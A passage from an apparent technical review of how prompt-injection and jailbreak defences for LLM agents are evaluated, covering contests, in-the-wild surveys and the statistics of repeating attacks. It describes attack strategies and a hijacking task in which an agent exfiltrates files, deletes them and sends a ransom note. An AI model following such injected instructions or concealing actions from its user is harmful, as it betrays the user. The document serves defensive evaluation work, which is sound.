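Nasr and colleagues left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because their attack would almost always have failed in the scenarios they had chosen. The twelve defences they broke therefore don't show whether this group, which includes CaMeL, is secure. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads the outside material but cannot use tools, and ordinary code checks where the inputs to each tool call came from. Even an attacker who completely fools the second model cannot choose what the agent does next.

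Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested. Two others that restrict the agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, also resisted attacks well in AgentDojo. Progent limits which tools the agent may call for a given task, and ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as the payee, came from outside material. On GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52% of the time with no defence. Several of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its result deserves some caution.

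These defences can make the agent less useful. CaMeL caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered that share by at most seven percentage points in AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a second set of more open-ended tasks, ROPE kept most of the agents' usefulness, but Progent reduced the two agents' completion rates from 47% and 37% to below 7%. Agents that complete so few tasks are hard to hijack, so a low attack success rate there is little evidence that Progent stops attacks.

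*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent separately on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The stored attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack tried to persuade the language model that writes Progent's rules to permit the malicious action, and succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

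An adaptive attack that does worse than the stored one is usually a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the request as routine also made the agent less likely to act on it. They used one hand-written template, with no loop to improve it, and they work for a company that builds its products on this type of defence. They acknowledge the limits and call the result one small data point. The larger test by Ma and colleagues is better evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks.

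Simple checks in ordinary code can also withstand attacks when the developers know exactly what they want to protect. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked each reply in application code before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can detect a known secret far more easily than a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that restricting an agent's actions does not prevent false text either.

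### Jailbreaks on recent Claude models

The experiments on agents mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared stored and adaptive jailbreaks on newer models. The study first covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1. Nicola Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is independent of Anthropic.

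The lab started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and attacked the models through their public interface. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies, drops the weak versions and develops the promising ones. Iterative refinement repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to refusals. Persuasion rewrites each request once, without feedback, using a framing such as an appeal to authority. The stored family applies six fixed transformations, including ciphers and a standard role-play template.

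An automated scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from different companies then reviewed them. The lab counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the reply harmful. The panel upheld only 15.5% of the flagged successes in one campaign and 93.8% in another.

| Attack family | Adapts to replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
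| Iterative refinement | Yes | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
| Persuasion | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed transformations | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The rows count attempts differently. The study counts a whole tree search as one attempt, even though it can try many prompts for one request, but counts each fixed transformation separately. On Opus 4.8, the six fixed transformations produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks in total. Even if each came from a different request, they would have succeeded on only 1.0% of the requests. Tree search would still have done about eight times better, rather than the roughly fifty times implied by the raw percentages.

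Learning from the target's replies explains only part of that advantage. Persuasion uses no feedback, yet it did nearly as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. About half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, when the attacker had seen little or nothing of the target's behaviour. Much of the advantage apparently comes from writing a new and plausible framing for each request, which fixed ciphers and well-known role-plays don't provide.

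Tree search succeeded less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 also returned no text to 44% of the prompts in the tree-search and persuasion campaigns, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. An empty reply to a harmful request is still a good outcome, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5 is harder to manipulate when it does answer.

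The most striking comparison in the study, and the least reliable, is for persuasion, which succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The lab changed the attacking model between the two rounds, so a better attacker may account for some of the rise. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success in every family by a similar amount. Success did not rise evenly, but different attacking models can be good at different things, and he defends only the direction of the change and treats its size as uncertain. He suggests rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker. The lab's software logs every attempt, so the lab could also replay the first round's persuasion prompts against Fable 5.1. Those prompts never depended on the target's replies, so replaying them would weaken the attack very little.

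## Competitions and interviews with human attackers

In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, including those where the automated search failed. A team that wants attacks of this quality needs to know how people find them and whether the people who enter contests resemble the attackers in its threat model.

### How attackers describe their work

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who spent time making language models misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each of them for further names. The interviewees included security testers, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers invited them to share their screens and attack a model live.

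Few of the hobbyists worked from a plan. They tried something, read the reply and used it to choose their next attempt, which is close to what Kaner meant by exploratory testing. Most spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and one described "a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. They relied on a feel for what a model would do, and some happily admitted that they didn't know why their tricks worked. One said his collection was more like a pile of powders and potions than a "toolbox", because people know what a tool does.

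Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. A strategy is a general idea, such as persuading the model or setting up a fictional world. A technique is one way to carry it out, such as starting with a small request and escalating. Techniques often went out of date sooner than strategies, and a particular prompt could stop working from one week to the next. A stored attack preserves a single prompt, which is the part of the interviewees' knowledge that goes out of date soonest.

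The attackers also constantly borrowed from one another, swapping screenshots on Twitter, Reddit and Discord. Even professional red teamers in the study used Twitter to build their collections. Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should, so another team would struggle to reproduce their work even with their full cooperation.

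The paper defines the red teaming of language models as manual and non-malicious, but both traits partly reflect how the researchers chose their subjects. They looked for people who craft prompts by hand and share their results openly, and someone with malicious aims would have been unlikely to volunteer. The interviews are therefore good evidence about enthusiasts in the first weeks of ChatGPT, but weak evidence about anyone else.

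### A contest on thirteen models

A prize contest brings many attackers together and records everything they try. NIST considers such contests particularly useful for models that already resist known stored attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts public red-teaming events. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI contributed to the analysis method. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models.

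In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox and must make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most of the 41 scenarios likewise required the attacker to make the agent do something harmful and give the user no sign of it in its reply. A program checked what the agent did, and a language model scored the reply for concealment. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface.

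Players made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates were much higher when counted by scenario. Players beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%), not counting four scenarios from a trial round.

The contest compared models more fairly than most tests do, because the site hid their names behind random labels and most models drew between 130 and 160 players. But players moved freely between models and scenarios, and the top 50 players accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes, so the results mainly show how well thirteen models withstood a few dozen very active people.

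Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning that looked like the model's own, worked 4.3% of the time. Most of the others worked between 3% and 4% of the time, and emotional appeals had the lowest rate, at 1.6%. Knowing only an attack's strategy therefore does little to help a tester predict whether it will work.

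Individual players seem to have mattered more. The largest group of near-identical successful attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. One player wrote all 63 of these attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found four other groups that worked across several scenarios, and three of those also came from one player each.

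For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so players had not run out of working attacks when the contest closed. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and some of the faster increases coincided with the discovery of a template that worked widely, so the number of successes is a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses a model has.

### Why attacks on strong models worked on weaker ones

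After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks once on every model that could run it. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Another 276 had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models. Practically none of these worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

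The paper suggests that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses. Simpler tricks can work on weaker models. This may be right, but the results would look much the same if attacks simply varied in strength and models in resistance. An attack that worked on the most resistant model would then usually work on the others, whatever weakness it exploited.

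The choice of scenarios may also have contributed. The successful attacks on Opus 4.5 all came from a minority of scenarios, which may be easier against any model. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that players could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may inflate the transfer rates.

Whatever the cause, attacks that beat a robust model are better for a developer to store. They are also the hardest to get, since only 44 of the 2,679 came from attempts against Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat only weak models are a poor substitute, as Hofer and colleagues also found with GPT-5.

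### Counting attackers instead of prompts

The contest's main figures count attempts, but a company usually wants to know how many attackers succeed. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this. They work for Lakera, a security company whose online game Gandalf has drawn more than a million players since 2023. Players try to extract a password from a language model. Entering the correct password unlocks the next level and proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the model's reply.

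The paper's threat model, D-SEC (short for Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), treats one attacker's whole series of attempts against a defence as a session. Each attempt can draw on the replies to earlier ones. For session i, Bᵢ is 1 if every attack failed and 0 if one succeeded. Over n sessions, the attacker failure rate is

AFR = (B₁ + … + Bₙ) / n

Suppose 100 strangers each send the email assistant 20 messages, and 30 of the strangers each succeed with one message. The attack success rate is 1.5% per message, but the attacker failure rate is only 70%. If each stranger had sent a single message, the attacker failure rate would be one minus the attack success rate.

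This measure is closer to what the company cares about, but it depends on how persistent the attackers are. A player who gets bored after two attempts counts in the defence's favour. The same defence would score worse against people with more patience or more to gain.

D-SEC measures the effect on ordinary users separately, because a system that blocks everybody is secure but useless. The developer chooses the defence that maximises

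V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Here Q is security, which can be measured by the attacker failure rate. R is usefulness, such as the share of ordinary users' sessions that finish without a block. The developer sets λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much usefulness matters.

Data on whole sessions can also be used to assess defences that a test of single prompts would miss. In late 2024, Lakera collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in a randomised version of the game. Pfister and colleagues took the attacks that had got past every defence they were comparing and calculated that ending a session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of them. This is because the players had already triggered the combined defence several times while looking for something that worked. Replaying only the successful messages would not have triggered the rule.

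The 75% figure is probably optimistic because the players did not face this limit. Attackers who did could probe more carefully or open a new account. The rule would also lock out some ordinary users whose requests look suspicious.

### Manual, automated and mixed attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares how often single attempts succeed with how often attackers eventually succeed. It uses data from Crucible, a site where people try to get past the protections on language models, often to extract a hidden string. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Only 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

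The study mainly compared how well people do by hand and with a program that sends attempts for them. Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried, while those who used any automation solved 69.5%. Within the automation group, the rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mixture of automated and manual sessions.

Some of this advantage comes from how Mulla and colleagues decided which sessions were automated. Users did not report their methods, so the team inferred them. It first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier and had language models review the likely cases. The number of requests was the classifier's most important feature. Sessions labelled automated averaged 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. A person who gave up after five tries would therefore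 count as a manual failure, so the comparison is partly between users who kept trying and users who stopped early.

Users who solved a puzzle quickly by hand had no reason to write a program, so the mixed group probably contains many who had already tried by hand and failed. The lower figure for mixed work therefore doesn't show that human involvement makes automated attacks less effective. The same selection affects the comparison of speed. The median successful manual attack took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one 11.6, but Mulla and colleagues point out that people tend to automate only when they find a puzzle difficult.

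Two puzzles in the paper illustrate the difference. In one, a chatbot had to protect a table in a database. An automated attacker varied its requests and failed 613 times before the chatbot revealed the table's contents in the same reply in which it refused to. In the other, a person got a secret out on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the ideas and use programs to work through the variations. This is sensible advice, though their figures don't test it.

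### Players and attackers in real use

Contest players have advantages that most criminals lack. In the Gray Swan contest, they saw the whole conversation before writing an attack, knew which action they had to trigger, and could read the agent's reply immediately. They could try again without losing an account or risking arrest. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any filters they normally put around their models. A stranger attacking the email assistant would have little of this help and would often get no reply.

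Less realistic settings may also have helped players. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios, which Gray Swan based on transcripts of real coding work, and 4.8% of the time in scenarios with software tools, some of which a language model simulated. Dziemian and colleagues think the coding scenarios' greater realism may explain their lower rate, though players also spread their effort unevenly.

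They call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. This is too strong, because the rates average over everyone who entered, including beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better. The rules also limited players to one piece of text and one turn. An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also had cash prizes and live leaderboards but let players build up an attack over several turns. A prize also gives nobody a reason to spend months on one target, as a thief after valuable files might.

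There is little evidence about real attackers. The broadest surveys look for prompt injections planted on the public web, where they are easiest to find. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for familiar injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to discard pages that only discussed prompt injection. Most of what remained was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away.

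A few pages made crude attempts to steal data or delete the user's files. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no count, so the increase could be from a very small number.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators had planted about 80% of the instructions. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 cases, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template asked the model to return random numbers. In tests on 13 models, the instructions worked at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the model received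 the page with its structure intact.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds findings from Forcepoint, a security company. Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. However, neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

These attacks are much cruder than the ones that win contests, and many look like the work of curious people such as those Inie and colleagues interviewed. If a company mainly worries about instructions its agent might find on ordinary web pages, replaying a few dozen known templates may be a more realistic test than hiring a skilled red teamer.

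But Google and Khodayari and colleagues both searched for known phrases, so they were bound to find familiar templates and could easily miss attacks that were worded differently. They also couldn't see into private inboxes, where someone who wanted the email assistant's files would send an attack. Their surveys are therefore poor evidence that skilled attackers are rare.

### Why a contest is not a regression test

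Suppose the email company holds a contest in April and another in October, and the success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 3%. The rise may come from a change in the players rather than in the assistant. Some of October's players will have practised in April or read about the winning attacks, and some of April's best players may not have returned. When 50 people account for 88% of the activity, a few absences can change the result. On Crucible, a single user made nearly 18% of all attempts.

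Ordinary error margins don't account for differences between groups of attackers. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% attack success rate against agents with software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated each attempt as independent, although most came from the same few dozen people. Another group attacking the same models could easily produce a rate well outside that interval.

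The mix of players can change even during a single game. Gandalf players got through fewer levels on average when the model had a narrow task, such as summarising text, than when it was a general chatbot. But among those who reached the last level, about 6% beat it in the narrow versions and 3% in the general one, probably because the harder early levels in the narrow versions had already eliminated the weaker players.

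Pfister and colleagues partly addressed this problem by randomising the order of the three middle levels, so that practice would not favour one defence over another. Players had sent each attack to only one defence, so the researchers replayed the last prompt from every session against all three to learn which attacks each would stop. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three defences.

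The company could learn more from October's contest by entering April's version of the assistant alongside the new one, under random labels. The same people would then attack both versions in the same weeks, so any difference in results would depend much less on who took part. This would divide the players' effort between two targets. It would also work only if the company could still run the old version with its original model.

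Gray Swan changes its contest from round to round. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for each. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a newer contest that tests agents in the software that runs them in real products, which should make the targets more realistic. These changes keep the contest relevant but make its success rates unsuitable for tracking progress between rounds. The attacks are easier to reuse, though many failed when Dziemian and colleagues retried them on the same model each had originally beaten.

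## Studies that repeat the same attack

Saved attacks often fail when replayed, partly because teams save them after a single success. Suppose contest players submit 1,000 attacks, of which 100 work half the time and 900 work 2% of the time. If the players try each attack once, about 50 of the strong attacks and 18 of the weak ones will succeed. The organisers save those 68, but only about 37% of them will succeed on a replay, even though neither the attacks nor the model has changed.

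When replaying the same attack text gives a different result, the model may have sampled different words, the server may have done its arithmetic in a different order, the judge may have scored the response differently, or the provider may have replaced the model. Rerunning an automated attack, instead of replaying the text it found, can also produce a different text.

### Sampling, servers and model changes

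*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect of random sampling by sending 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four small open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed, labels varied across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of requests at temperature 1 and 5% to 12% at temperature 0.

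Many of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 25% to 11%. Requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether complying does harm, were by far the least stable. An attack with a clear-cut outcome would probably give steadier results.

Answers still vary at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of the serving software SGLang, explains that the size of a batch changes how the server splits up long sums. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two candidate words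 are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new word.

Engineers can remove this variation with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers on standard software but only one with the modified routines, which were slower. Customers of a hosted model generally can't make that change themselves. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

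A model's answer can change in wording without becoming more or less safe. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports no overall effect of batching on refusals, in a test that could detect a change of about 4.7 percentage points. A few individual results did change, more often towards unsafe answers, but those changes disappeared with routines whose output doesn't depend on batch size. Server variation is therefore probably a minor source of noise in a suite's overall score, though it can still change the result of a borderline case.

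Unannounced model changes are harder to measure. Researchers who repeat attacks mostly use open models, whose weights they can hold fixed. Monteuuis and colleagues say their method does not cover differences between versions of a hosted service. The developers of the email assistant could watch for such changes by rerunning a few stored attacks that succeed about half the time. If one of these succeeds in 50 of 100 runs one week and 70 of 100 the next, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 200 comparisons. An attack that always fails would not help, because it would probably still fail every time after a modest change in the model.

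### Success within k attempts

If a stored attack succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula applies to one case at a time. Using the average success rate across cases overstates success within k tries whenever the cases differ. If every case has p = 2%, then 100 tries on each will succeed at least once in about 87% of cases. If half the cases have p = 4% and the other half 0%, the average is still 2%, but 100 tries on each will succeed at least once in only 49% of cases, which is nearly all of the vulnerable half.

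Success rates clearly differed between cases in the hijacking experiment by NIST's CAISI, where 25 tries per attack raised average success from 57% to 80%. If every case had had a 57% chance per try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and success would have reached practically 100%. In most of the 20% of cases where every try failed, the attack must almost never work. An attack with a success rate of 10% or more would fail 25 independent tries in a row at most 7% of the time, so at least 13% of the cases must have had a rate below 10%.

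The developers would want to know why the attacks failed in those cases. In one of CAISI's tasks, the attacker instructed the agent to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand. An agent may try to follow these instructions but fail because there are many steps. In that case, a more capable model could be easier to exploit.

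### Predicting many attempts from a few

Trying every case 1,000 times takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method for predicting the result from about 100 tries. It assumes that each harmful request has its own success probability and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, α and β. These can be set so that most requests fall near 0, most fall near 1, or many fall at both ends.

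SABER chooses the values that best explain how often each request succeeded in the small test. The expected share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then approximately

C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If every request had the same success probability, the unbroken share would shrink exponentially. Under SABER's assumption it shrinks much more slowly, because the requests that survive the early tries are mostly the hard ones. A smaller α means that more requests have a probability close to zero, so extra tries help less. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

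A team that has already measured the unbroken share after n tries doesn't need C:

unbroken after N tries = unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

A Beta distribution with α of about 0.22 would fit CAISI's two averages. Raising the number of tries from 25 to 250 would then reduce the share of unbroken cases from 20% to about 12%. This is only a rough guess, since two averages aren't enough to tell whether a Beta distribution describes CAISI's cases well.

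An alternative is to put each request's own observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This avoids averaging, but it predicts that a request with no successes in the small test will never succeed. An attack with a 0.5% success rate has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries, yet it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues compared both methods' predictions with actual results for 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. When each method used 100 tries to predict the success rate within 1,000, the simple method was wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average and SABER by 1.7. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalisation eventually succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with the 77% predicted by the simple method and the 89% predicted by SABER.

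The best attack for one try may not be the best for many. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that attackers add to a harmful request, beat the random changes on a single try against GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries and led 93% to 75% at 1,000.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal on an older open model, Vicuna-7B. DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one answer per request. A rewriting attack that ran five searches, with up to five revisions in each, succeeded on 64%. The team then allowed DeepInception five answers per request and limited the rewriting attack to one search with up to five revisions. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

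If every request had a 32% chance of success on each try, five independent tries would have raised DeepInception's success rate to 85%, so the requests again varied in difficulty. Rewriting lost starting points as well as answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment and don't claim statistical significance, but a fall from 32 successes to 8 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

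SABER's predictions apply to an attacker who keeps repeating the same method, not to one who learns from failures. They also predict the success rate as measured by a particular judge, whose errors add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of failed attacks as successful, and its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 tries per request, it would label at least one attack successful on 39.5% of requests even if no attack had worked. With 1,000 tries, that would happen on practically all requests.

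### Repeating the search

An automated attack usually searches partly at random, so it may end with a different text each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this variation in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to learn whether different defences fail on the same requests. They attacked an undefended Vicuna-7B with 100 harmful requests, using a genetic search, which starts with a pool of prompts, keeps the best ones and recombines their sentences over 30 rounds. They ran the search three times from different random seeds, and it succeeded on about 74% of requests.

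They compared the runs using φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no results. If two runs succeed on shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, and both succeed on a share p₁₂, then

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The value is 1 if both runs succeed on the same requests, and 0 if they overlap only as much as chance would produce. The three pairs of runs gave 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, that average means about 15 of the 100 requests had different results in two runs, even though the overall rate barely changed.

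About seven of those 15 would go from success to failure. Developers who patch a model and rerun the attack might credit the patch for seven new failures, but a second run against the unpatched model would have produced about as many.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also graded one run's answers repeatedly, split the gradings into two sets and took the majority verdict in each. The two sets of verdicts agreed at an average φ of 0.93, so most of the variation between runs came from the search, not the judge. The server added a little more variation, as 6.3% of the answers changed when the researchers sent 700 prompts again at temperature 0.

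Repeatability was lower where attacks succeeded less often:

| Attack | Undefended model | Success rate | φ between pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Vicuna-7B | 74% | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Rewriting by a language model | Vicuna-7B | 22% | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Genetic search | Llama-2-7b | 15% | 0.17 to 0.50 |

The language-model attack had about a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two methods. The Llama 2 result is still a warning for anyone testing a model that resists most attacks, because its average φ of 0.30 implies that a second run would break only about six of the 15 requests the first run broke. The first two runs had a φ of 0.50, and the third showed how unstable the attack was. A team therefore needs at least three runs, preferably more, before relying on an estimate of how repeatable a search is.

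### Repeating the judgement

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four jailbreak methods on five open models. Two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe, served as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of relying on a single verdict, lowered attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompts, success fell from 96% to 80%.

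This drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0, so it came entirely from the judge giving different verdicts on the same answers. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered success by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. The paper's introduction says that a higher judge temperature inflates success, but the results show the opposite. The paper also gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, so its smaller differences deserve little weight.

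The ten-verdict rule itself causes some of the fall. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The rule removes chance false positives, but it also discards real successes, and an attacker needs only one success. Alotaibi and Ahmed judged each answer five times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random errors in both directions if the judge is right more than half the time.

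Their judge still gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls at temperature 0. It could also be consistently wrong. One of the researchers labelled a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Where the judge had given the same verdict all five times, the researcher agreed with it on only 79% of answers. The judge also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, 167 of which a second judge counted as successful attacks. Recording all 240 as failures would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences.

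Replacing the judge can change a result much more than rerunning it. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, including one that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and translated the answers back. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, put that attack's success rate at 96%. A language model that checked whether answers were specific and convincing put it at 2.7%. In 31 of 50 answers, one target model had merely translated the request into English.

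The team also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times with no jailbreak. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, while the language-model judge found one for 50% of them. An informal manual check put the share at about 42%, and some of the answers that keyword matching had accepted were incoherent. Llama 2 had refused all 50 requests when the team asked once, so even 42% is a large increase. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

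### A pass rule for a regression test

Suppose the planted email got files out of the email assistant in 30% of runs before the patch. If the patch did nothing, n runs would all come out clean with probability 0.7ⁿ. This chance of a false all-clear falls below 5% at nine runs. For a flaw that showed in a share p of runs, the developers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

clean runs. A flaw that showed in 5% of runs needs 59, and one that showed in 1% needs 299.

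The formula treats p as known, but developers often estimate it from a few runs. If they saw three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%. At that rate, nine runs would miss an unfixed flaw more than half the time. Using 7% instead of 30% in the formula raises the requirement to 42 runs.

Nine clean runs don't show that the flaw is gone. A patch that reduced the success rate from 30% to 5% would still produce nine clean runs 63% of the time. By the rule of three, developers need about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, however often the flaw appeared before the patch.

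The runs should also vary as they would in real use. Fifty-nine replays at temperature 0 on an idle server may be little more than 59 copies of one result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using deterministic settings as a control, but not as the only test of a product that normally samples at random.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request for finding the label a model receives most often. On Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label from three samples matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. A flaw that appears in 5% of runs would almost never change the majority label, and three samples are far too few to rule it out.

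Large suites also produce false alarms. If each of 500 cases has a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, the developers should expect five false alarms each time they use the suite, and they will get at least one 99% of the time. Repeating each case increases the number of false alarms. If the judge wrongly reports a success once in 1,000 runs, a case that needs 59 clean runs has a 5.7% chance of a false alarm, or about 29 across the suite.

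The developers could allow each case one failure. To keep the same protection against a flaw that appears in 5% of runs, they would then need 93 runs per case instead of 59, but the expected number of false alarms would fall from 29 to about two. Or they could keep the stricter rule and have someone read the flagged answers, which would catch errors that the judge makes every time. Where a program can check the outcome, as with files leaving an account, false alarms should be rare enough for the developers to investigate every failure.

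## Test sets built from published and crowdsourced attacks

Replaying an attack many times is only informative if each run starts from the same situation. For the red teamer's email that first got files out of the email assistant, that situation includes the other messages in the inbox, the wording of the user's request for a summary, and the version of the model the company was running. If the developers save only the email, they will later replay it in a different situation, and if it fails, they won't know whether their patch was the reason.

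### A record for one stored attack

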